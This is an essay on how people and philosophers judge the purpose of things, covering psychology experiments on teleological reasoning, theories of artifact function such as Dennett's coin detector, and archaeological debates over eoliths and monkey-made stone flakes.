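Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people accept a purpose when a thing's structure fits it well, which they call "structure-function fit". The aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar, uses its very long, thin middle finger to pull grubs out of wood, and the finger looks well suited to the task. But the finger also fits the purpose given in a legend of the Sakalava people, which says the aye-aye enters houses at night and uses it to cut sleeping people's arteries.

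To test the idea, they asked their 171 participants to rate from one to seven how well each feature suited its supposed function. With each extra point, the odds that the person had accepted the purpose rose by a factor of about 1.6 in the hurried group and 2.1 in the other. The fit seemed to matter just as much for non-living things as for living ones. This fit also explains why adults, even in a hurry, readily reject a sentence like "animals grow fur because they need to smell things", which someone who simply liked explanations that give a purpose should accept.

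Participants rated the fit after judging the explanations, so they may have given high ratings to whatever they had already accepted. Liquin and Lombrozo point out that the rating question mentioned only the feature and the function, not whether one explained the other. We can agree that a nose is well shaped for holding up glasses without thinking this is why noses have that shape. Still, collecting the ratings from a separate group would have removed much of the doubt.

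Fit mattered more when people had plenty of time, which is a little surprising, because reflection should have weakened its influence if it produced only a snap judgment. Liquin and Lombrozo warn that hurried answers are also more random, which could hide the effect. But people may well keep using fit when they think carefully, and they would be right to, since a good fit is rarely an accident in living things. Harvey reasoned in much the same way from the valves in the veins.

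Adults can also consider more than how well a thing suits a use. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, found that people accepted a purpose only if the function had helped to bring the thing about through a process they could see as general. This is close to Wright's formula, which was the starting point for their experiments. By this test, extracting grubs is a purpose of the aye-aye's finger, but holding up glasses is not a purpose of the nose. People seem to have roughly the right concept of purpose, but misjudge cases when they don't know a thing's history.

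### Trees as homes for birds

Liquin and Lombrozo still count the answers about rocks and rain as mistakes. The psychologists ojalehto, Waxman and Medin question this in *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013). Someone who says that clouds are for giving animals water may be describing how animals depend on clouds, from the animals' point of view. She may not mean that anyone designed clouds, or that animals' thirst produces them.

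ojalehto and colleagues give the example of jays and pine trees in the mountains of California. Asked whether the pines grow there because they are homes for birds, a Western biology student will probably say no and talk about seeds. But the jays spread those seeds and eat insects that damage the trees, and where the birds have left, the pines do badly. So "yes" would be a reasonable answer if the question is about how the two depend on each other. The researchers think such answers are common among Indigenous peoples such as the Menominee. These peoples often know far more about local plants and animals than the people who write the tests, so their answers are unlikely to come from misunderstanding nature.

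This theory isn't based on a new experiment, and it fits some of the evidence better than the rest. It fits the finding that Kelemen's fourth graders preferred purposes that benefited others. The first graders' preference for explanations in which rocks protect themselves is harder to explain, because it isn't obvious that a rock has a point of view to take. The theory also doesn't explain why physicists would think more about ecological relations when they have only three seconds to respond.

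A follow-up question could separate the two readings. After a child says that a rock is pointy so that animals can scratch themselves, we could ask whether it would have been pointy if no animals had ever lived there. If the child says yes, they were describing a use, but if they say no, they are making a false claim about what caused the rock to be pointy.

### Knowing how it turned out

In all these studies people judge a thing that already exists, so they may be inferring its purpose from the result. Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) how strongly knowing a result can affect a judgment. His participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. On average, those who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about one in three, while those who were told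 that the British had won put it at more than half. Groups told that one of the other outcomes had happened also gave higher estimates for that outcome.

Some adjustment might be reasonable, because a British victory is evidence that the British were stronger than the passage suggested. So in a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still gave that outcome too high a probability, so they apparently couldn't tell how much knowing it had influenced them.

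Fischhoff's participants estimated probabilities and were not asked what the war was for, so applying his result to purpose takes an extra step, from "bound to happen" to "meant to happen". Someone who watches a swallow arrive at a reed bed may feel that it was always going to end up there, and then easily conclude that it meant to go there. We could test this by showing some people only the first half of several flights and others the whole flights, then asking both groups to name the goal. If the first group named many different places while nearly everyone in the second named the place where the flight ended, hindsight would explain much of the second group's agreement. We could then watch repeated flights by the same bird to see which group was closer to the truth.

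### From a bias to a mistake

When philosophers find that people are biased towards purpose, they sometimes quickly conclude that we should ignore people's judgments. According to an abstract in PhilArchive's *Citations of Teleological Notions in Biology*, David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer found in 2017 that people tend to think several things make up a whole when the result serves a purpose. They concluded that metaphysicians should dismiss these intuitions.

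People's bias toward seeing purpose makes their judgments of purpose weaker evidence, but it doesn't make those judgments false. They should be checked rather than dismissed, just as a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is still a reason to look in the kitchen. William Harvey presumably shared this bias, and he was right about the purpose of the valves in the veins.

The reliability of such judgments also depends on how common purposes are among the things being judged. Suppose someone recognises 90% of the things that have a purpose, but also sees a purpose in 30% of those that have none. If half of 1,000 things have a purpose, she will say "purpose" 600 times and be right 450 times, or 75% of the time. If only 50 of the 1,000 have a purpose, she will say it 330 times and be right only 45 times, or about 14%. The same person could therefore judge the parts of animals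 well but stones on a beach very badly, because purposes are much rarer among the stones.

Liquin and Lombrozo's participants accepted 52% of the false purposes, but those sentences were meant to be tempting, so we can't assume that people go wrong half the time in ordinary life. None of the ten true purposes among the control sentences was about living things, so we also don't know from this study how often people correctly recognise the function of a wing or a heart. We would need to know that before calling them unreliable about biology.

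Researchers also have to decide which answers are wrong. The 2013 study dropped three sentences because people disagreed about whether the purposes in them were unwarranted. In Liquin and Lombrozo's study, people who agreed that "Nature is a powerful being" accepted more of the purposes, as did those who believed that God designed living things. If their answers are wrong, they may still have reasoned sensibly from mistaken beliefs.

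The same problem arises in classrooms. Kampourakis (2020) argues in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* that explaining a feature by what it does is not wrong in itself, since explanations by natural selection do the same. A student who says that zebras have stripes to deter flies may be right, but she is wrong if she thinks somebody gave zebras stripes for that reason. A test that records only her first answer doesn't show whether she thinks this.

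De Smedt and De Cruz approach the question through Kant, who thought that reason naturally falls into certain illusions but also that looking for purpose is a useful rule for inquiry. These ideas are compatible, because asking what a thing is for can be a good way to begin even if people tend to believe the first answer that comes to mind.

Answers about pointy rocks can safely be marked right or wrong, because none of the five views of purpose implies that a rock is pointy in order to stop animals sitting on it. Answers about hurricanes are harder to mark, because if most people said that a hurricane has no goal, someone who bases purpose on self-maintenance could say that they were wrong. No survey can settle that dispute, because we would have to settle it before marking the answers.

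We can still check judgments that lead to a prediction. Spoiling the food separated the briefly trained rats, which had been pressing the lever to get it, from those that pressed out of habit. We could show people films of both groups from before the food was spoiled, ask which rats were pressing to get food, and compare their answers with what the rats did after it was spoiled. We could also ask the same people whether guppies' colours have a purpose, before running an experiment like Endler's. Finally, we could ask them about the shapes of pebbles, which have no purpose on any of the five views. They would probably judge some kinds of case much more accurately than others.

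## What fixes the purpose of an artifact

Tools ought to be easier to judge than rocks or hurricanes, because somebody made them for a reason. A screwdriver is for turning screws, but some people keep an old one in the paint cupboard and use it only to lever the lids off paint tins. Philosophers disagree about whether that screwdriver is now for opening tins, because they base an artifact's purpose on different things, mainly the maker's intention, the user's plan, the history of copying, or whichever interpretation makes the best sense of the object.

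### One screwdriver, four answers

Most people would say that an artifact is for whatever its maker intended. On this view, the screwdriver in the paint cupboard is still for turning screws. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, rejects the view but reports that it dominates the literature. She quotes Valerie Hardcastle's remark that we can learn what a microwave oven is for by talking to the engineers.

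Some philosophers think that users' intentions can also fix an artifact's purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Karen Neander's account implies that a woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function. A screwdriver would then be for opening tins as soon as somebody tried to open one with it, and it would be hard to distinguish a purpose from a passing use.

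Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from what they call a use plan, a series of deliberate actions with one or more objects that is meant to reach a goal. Filling a percolator with water and its filter with coffee are steps in a use plan for making coffee. Roughly, a person can justifiably say that an object has a function if:

1. they believe that the object can do something, and that the plan works partly for that reason;
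2. they can justify these beliefs;
3. they have passed the plan on to others, or have received it from others along with word that its designer held the same beliefs.

One object can therefore have several purposes, depending on how it is used. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller for someone who takes a high dose for a headache and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day. A screwdriver is a tin opener when someone opens tins with it.

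Houkes and Vermaas still want to say that a screwdriver isn't really a paint-tin opener. They therefore call a use proper if it follows a plan that society has made official, usually because recognised designers drew it up. This gives designers back some of their authority. Opening a paint tin with a screwdriver works, and people have long taught one another to do it, so only its lack of official standing seems to make it improper.

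Ruth Millikan holds that an artifact's purpose, like a heart's, comes from the history of copying that produced it. Manufacturers make screwdrivers because earlier ones turned screws. People also use screwdrivers to open paint tins, but manufacturers would sell nearly as many if all paint tins had screw tops, so opening tins is a side effect of the screwdriver's shape.

Beth Preston accepts this as an account of what a thing is properly for. She adds a "system function", which is whatever the thing contributes to what people are doing with it now. Dinner plates, for example, are properly for holding food, but a plate under a potted plant functions as a saucer. Preston also thinks people copy intentions along with objects, since nobody in a society without plates could intend to put one under a plant.

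Daniel Dennett thinks we should work out what an artifact is for by asking what it would be good at. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) calls the inventor "just another user", who may know more than others about the device but has no final say. Old flat irons now make better bookends than irons, and an obsolete mainframe computer can make a good boat anchor. If a screwdriver's blade is too worn to grip a screw but still lifts lids, opening tins is probably the best interpretation of its purpose. But Dennett doesn't give the present user the final say either, because users can misjudge a thing or change their minds. He concludes that there need not be one right answer about what a thing is for.

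### Jammed zippers, amulets and totem poles

Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* collects cases that a good theory should handle. An early zipper might not work at all. An amulet against the evil eye has never protected anyone from it, assuming there is no evil eye. A totem pole may strengthen a group's sense of identity although nobody in the group intends it to. The table shows what each of the four views probably implies about these cases.

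| | Maker's intention | User's plan | History of copying | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First zipper, which jams** | Fastening clothes | Fastening, if the inventor had good reason to expect it to work | Nothing yet | Fastening, if it nearly works |
| **Amulet** | Protection | Nothing, unless believers can justify their belief | Not protection, but perhaps reassurance | Perhaps reassurance |
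| **Totem pole** | Not uniting the group | Not uniting the group | Uniting the group, if people put up more poles because of it | Perhaps uniting the group |

Millikan can avoid the awkward answer about the zipper as she does for new antibodies. She thinks that intentions have the function of producing things that do what we intend. A jammed zipper therefore gets its function from the intention behind it, even though no earlier zipper ever fastened anything. This seems right, but it means that her theory relies on the maker's intention when there was no earlier working artifact to copy. The alternative is to accept that failed prototypes have no function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that denying a function is much less plausible for amulets and useless medicines, because there are so many of them and people have made them for so long.

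Eaton objects to the view that an artifact's purpose comes from its maker, arguing that it would take something like magic for a person's goals to pass into a lump of matter. But a purpose doesn't have to be inside the object. It could be a relation between the object and its maker, just as a bicycle can belong to somebody without ownership being in its frame. Her examples of accidental inventions are a bigger problem for the view. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to make a malaria drug. Defenders can answer that somebody then noticed what the new material could do and decided to make more of it for that use, but that person need not be the original maker.

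Artiga combines intention with copying. An artifact clearly has a function when people have made more things of its type partly because earlier ones had a certain effect, and somebody designs, makes or intends to use this one for the same effect. A screwdriver's function of turning screws meets both conditions. The zipper and the totem pole each meet only one, so they would be less clear cases. This fits our hesitation about them fairly well, but the account doesn't settle which condition matters more when the two conflict.

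Dennett's approach has most trouble with objects that historians have misread. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought that an extendable wooden device called a cerce held up the stones of cathedral vaults during construction. John Fitchen later argued that the cerce would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template. Dennett uses this case to show that we interpret artifacts by asking what they would do well.

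Fitchen did reason this way, but he did so to find out what medieval builders had used the cerce for. Discovering now that it makes an excellent bookshelf would not affect whether Viollet-le-Duc was right. What a tool is good at is useful evidence of what it was made for, because competent people usually make tools that work. The evidence is weaker when the maker was incompetent, since a tool made to pit cherries is a cherry-pitter even if it does the job badly.

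### A coin detector moves to Panama

In 1987 Dennett described a "two-bitser", the part of an American drinks machine that tests the coins. A US quarter puts the device into a certain physical state, and the device accepts the coin. A metal disc of the right size and weight can put it into the same state, and we then say the device has made a mistake. But nothing inside the device determines whether it is a detector of quarters that sometimes fails or a detector of quarters and discs that never fails. That depends on what its designers, owners and users want it to accept.

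Suppose that somebody ships the device to Panama. Vending machines can't tell Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because the American mints that struck them used the same metal blanks. In its new job, the device is right to accept a quarter-balboa and wrong to accept a US quarter, although nothing inside it has changed. (Panama also uses US money, so we have to pretend that the owner of the machine doesn't want any.)

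Dennett agrees with Millikan that the device's purpose when it accepts its first coin in Panama depends on why it is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is already a quarter-balboa detector. If it arrived by mistake, it accepts the coin but does not become a quarter-balboa detector until somebody notices that it is useful and puts it to work.

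So we could take the device apart and still not know which coin it was for. Its structure does rule out some purposes, such as detecting banknotes. Moving the device doesn't change its purpose until somebody adopts it for a new job, so one that sits in a Panamanian warehouse waiting to be shipped back is still for detecting quarters.

### Are our own purposes borrowed?

Most philosophers would accept this account of coin detectors, but many deny that anything similar is true of people. Dennett imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet that has "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could distinguish from horses. When Jones sees one, he may be wrongly thinking that it is a horse or rightly thinking that it is a schmorse. Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske hold that there is a fact about what he thinks, even if nobody can discover it. They believe that human thoughts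 have "original intentionality", meaning that the thoughts are about things in their own right, whereas a coin detector's states are about coins only because people use the detector that way.

Dennett thinks that our thoughts are no different in principle from the detector's states, and that there may be no further fact about Jones. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the capsule they sleep in. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, some of which may be against the sleeper's interests. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are only borrowed from the sleeper, then ours are borrowed too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes.

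*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett has not shown that human thoughts lack content of their own, and holds that street signs and other artifacts get their meaning from thoughts. Dretske made the more limited reply that a robot could acquire original intentionality by learning from its surroundings, but could not have it when first switched on. Fodor objected that there is no clear moment when a state finishes acquiring its meaning.

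Nahas argues that we can't explain agents' goals by treating agents as artifacts, as comparisons like Dennett's do, because giving an artifact's function means explaining how it contributes to some agent's goal.

It seems to me the weak point in Dennett's comparison is that genes don't want anything, as he himself emphasises.

The coin detector gets its new purpose from a franchise-holder who wants to sell drinks, but natural selection has no aims from which we could get ours. It may have caused us to have purposes that are still our own, much as a woman who learned to love mountains from her parents climbs them for her own reasons. This doesn't show that our thoughts are always as definite as Fodor supposed, and there may still be no answer in Jones's case.

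### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

The cyberneticist Stafford Beer dealt with intentions more bluntly, through the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He applied it mainly to organisations, and said there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose was to do what it constantly failed to do.

The maxim corrects the common mistake of taking a stated purpose at face value. Suppose a company opens a complaints office and announces that the office's purpose is to help customers. The office settles two complaints in every thousand, and the managers keep funding it because most customers give up. The announcement is then a poor guide to what the office is for. The maxim also draws attention to effects that nobody mentions because nobody intended them, like the totem pole's effect on the group.

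Taken literally, though, Beer's maxim makes every effect a purpose, so a car's purposes include polluting the air and making noise as well as carrying people. Houkes and Vermaas can say that only carrying people is a car's function, because the designers' plan relies on it. The maxim also implies that an artifact can't fail to serve its purpose. Artiga mentions Preston's example of bug zappers, which people buy to reduce the number of mosquitoes, although some evidence suggests that they may increase it. If they do, the maxim implies that increasing the number of mosquitoes is their purpose, so we could hardly say that they don't work.

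We can keep much of what is useful in the maxim by asking which effects explain why people keep a system going. If the managers would close the complaints office as soon as it began to settle every complaint, its purpose is probably to discourage customers. People would still buy cars if they were silent, so noise is a side effect. This test depends on what people would do if an effect stopped, which we may not be able to learn by watching what the system does now. The test is harder to apply to the bug zapper, because people keep buying it for an effect they only believe it has.

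### Flints that looked like tools

Archaeologists often can't ask the makers of an object what it was for or watch anyone use it. Eaton imagines a Martian archaeologist who comes to Earth after an explosion has killed everyone and finds two identical objects far apart. With microscopes and chemical tests, she could work out that they aren't trousers or tyres, but not what they were for.

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram suggests that we can sometimes guess whether a system was set up for a purpose by asking whether it does much beyond that purpose. He compares two simple computer rules that both produce a steadily growing pattern. One also produces a lot of irregular detail, so the other looks more like something a person chose for the job. Wolfram accepts that this is only a guess, and that traditional engineering seldom produces systems that do so little else. This test is even less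 helpful for early stone tools, which were crude.

In the late nineteenth century, Benjamin Harrison, a grocer in Kent, collected roughly chipped flints from the hills near his home. He and his supporters believed these "eoliths", or "dawn stones", were tools much older than any then known. Many would have made decent scrapers, so judging their purpose by what they would be good for supported Harrison's view.

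Sceptics looked for natural or accidental ways to produce the same chipping. In 1905 the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule reported that flints churned in the mixing vats of a cement works came to look like eoliths. Samuel Hazzledine Warren later described similar flints from beneath the Thanet Sand in Essex, where ground pressure had broken them. That deposit is more than 50 million years old, so no human could have made them.

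These findings showed that a flint could look like an eolith without anyone having worked it, but not that every eolith was natural. In 1939 Alfred Barnes proposed a test for whole collections. It works as follows:

1. On each flint, measure the angle between the surface where the force was applied and the scar that the flake left behind.
2. Count how many of these angles are obtuse, which for Barnes meant 90° or more.
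3. Treat the collection as human work only if no more than a quarter of the angles are obtuse.

The test makes sense because a toolmaker looks for an acute edge, where a blow will easily detach a flake and leave a sharp edge. Falling rocks and moving ground press on a flint wherever they happen to touch it. By Barnes's measurements, the disputed flints had far too many obtuse angles for toolmakers' work.

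The test is reliable only if the collection is representative. If 600 of 1,000 naturally broken flints had obtuse angles and 400 had acute ones, a collector who kept ten of the obtuse and 90 of the acute would have a collection that passed easily. Genuine tools can also fail, because people who break a stone by hammering it on an anvil often produce angles close to 90°. Even a correct result would show only that somebody had struck the stones, not that they wanted the flakes.

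### Flakes that monkeys make by accident

Wild monkeys have since shown that the last point matters. Bearded capuchins in the Serra da Capivara National Park in Brazil pound stones against other stones set in the rock, and sometimes lick the crushed surface. Tomos Proffitt and colleagues reported in 2016 that the pounding breaks off sharp flakes. They examined 111 broken stones, and about half had the smooth, shell-like fractures that archaeologists associate with deliberate toolmaking. Some stones had lost several flakes. Nobody saw the monkeys cut anything with the flakes or take any interest in them.

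In 2023 Proffitt and colleagues described a larger collection, of 1,119 pieces of stone, left by long-tailed macaques in Thailand. The macaques crack oil-palm nuts with stone hammers, and flakes come off when a hammer hits the stone underneath. These flakes fell within the range of those from early human sites between 3.3 and 1.56 million years old. The researchers thought archaeologists who had not seen the monkeys would probably have taken the whole collection for deliberate human work.

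Falling within the range is a fairly weak similarity. If early human flakes were between 20 and 80 millimetres long, a collection in which every flake was between 20 and 30 would fall within the range but have a very different average. Still, the overlap is enough to show that a sharp flake with the right kind of fracture is not proof that its maker wanted a sharp flake.

The monkeys break the stones deliberately, at least in Brazil, but the flakes are a by-product. If a capuchin began to cut fruit with a flake, the flake would become a tool without changing shape, much as the coin detector's purpose changed in Panama.

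### Site, quantity and wear

Archaeologists can learn more from where a stone lay than from its shape alone. Other stones could easily have chipped a flint found in river gravel as the water moved it. The same flint is better evidence of human activity if it lay in fine silt, because water slow enough to leave silt could not have carried it there. At Kanjera South in Kenya, about two million years ago, early humans used some stone from sources at least ten kilometres away. Flakes made by macaques tend to lie near pitted hammers and anvils, which would indicate nut-cracking even after the shells had rotted.

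The number of tool-like stones matters too, but only relative to how many stones could have broken by chance. If a million flints break naturally and one in a thousand looks like a scraper, a collector could find 1,000 "scrapers" that nobody made. Forty flakes that lie in one small area of silt and fit back together into a single block are harder to explain by chance. They would be good evidence that somebody struck the block there, but the macaques' collection shows that even a large number of flakes need not mean that anyone wanted them.

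Wear on a stone edge can show that somebody used it. In 1981 Lawrence Keeley and Nicholas Toth used a microscope to examine 56 stone pieces from Koobi Fora in Kenya, about 1.5 million years old. They found traces of use on nine. Four had cut meat, three had worked wood and two had cut soft plants. The other 47 may also have been used, since brief use doesn't always leave a visible trace.

Use doesn't prove design either, because people can pick up a stone that is already sharp. Use can even create a shape that looks designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an ordinary stone soon becomes round when someone uses it as a hammer. Perhaps the best single sign of intention is resharpening, which leaves fresh flake scars that cut through the worn part of an edge. These scars show that someone restored the edge after use had blunted it. In living things, this kind of recovery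 from a disturbance also suggests a goal.

### Do people go by the maker or the user?

Psychologists have tested which of these facts people rely on when they know all of them. In 2001 Adee Matan and Susan Carey told people about objects that someone had made for one purpose, such as making tea, and someone else now used for another, such as watering flowers. They asked what each object was. Adults and six-year-olds mostly went by what it was made for, but four-year-olds did this much less consistently.

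Tim German and Susan Johnson found a similar difference in 2002. When a designer intended an object for one use and another person used it for something else, adults sided with the designer more reliably than five-year-olds did. Young children may not yet see why the maker's intention should matter once someone else has the object.

In 2004, Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman challenged the importance of the maker. In one of their stories, a woman makes a mop by tying thick cloth to a stick, and a man later uses it to wipe up water. In other versions, the object comes about by accident or has plastic bags instead of cloth. People rated how well the object would work as a mop and whether "mop" was a good name for it. The plastic bags lowered the ratings much more than the lack of a designer did.

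These results don't necessarily conflict. Matan and Carey's objects could do either job, so their participants had little besides the objects' history to judge by. Plastic bags, by contrast, are bad at soaking up water, whatever anyone intended. People may first consider whether a thing can do a job, and then consider what its maker intended when it could do more than one.

The answer also depends on what the experimenter asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1992 study by Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson in which people called something a chair if it looked like one, even when they knew its maker meant it to hold plants. Malt and Sloman later found that the name people give an object depends on what they are trying to communicate. So someone could consistently call a pot a teapot and say that it is now for watering flowers.
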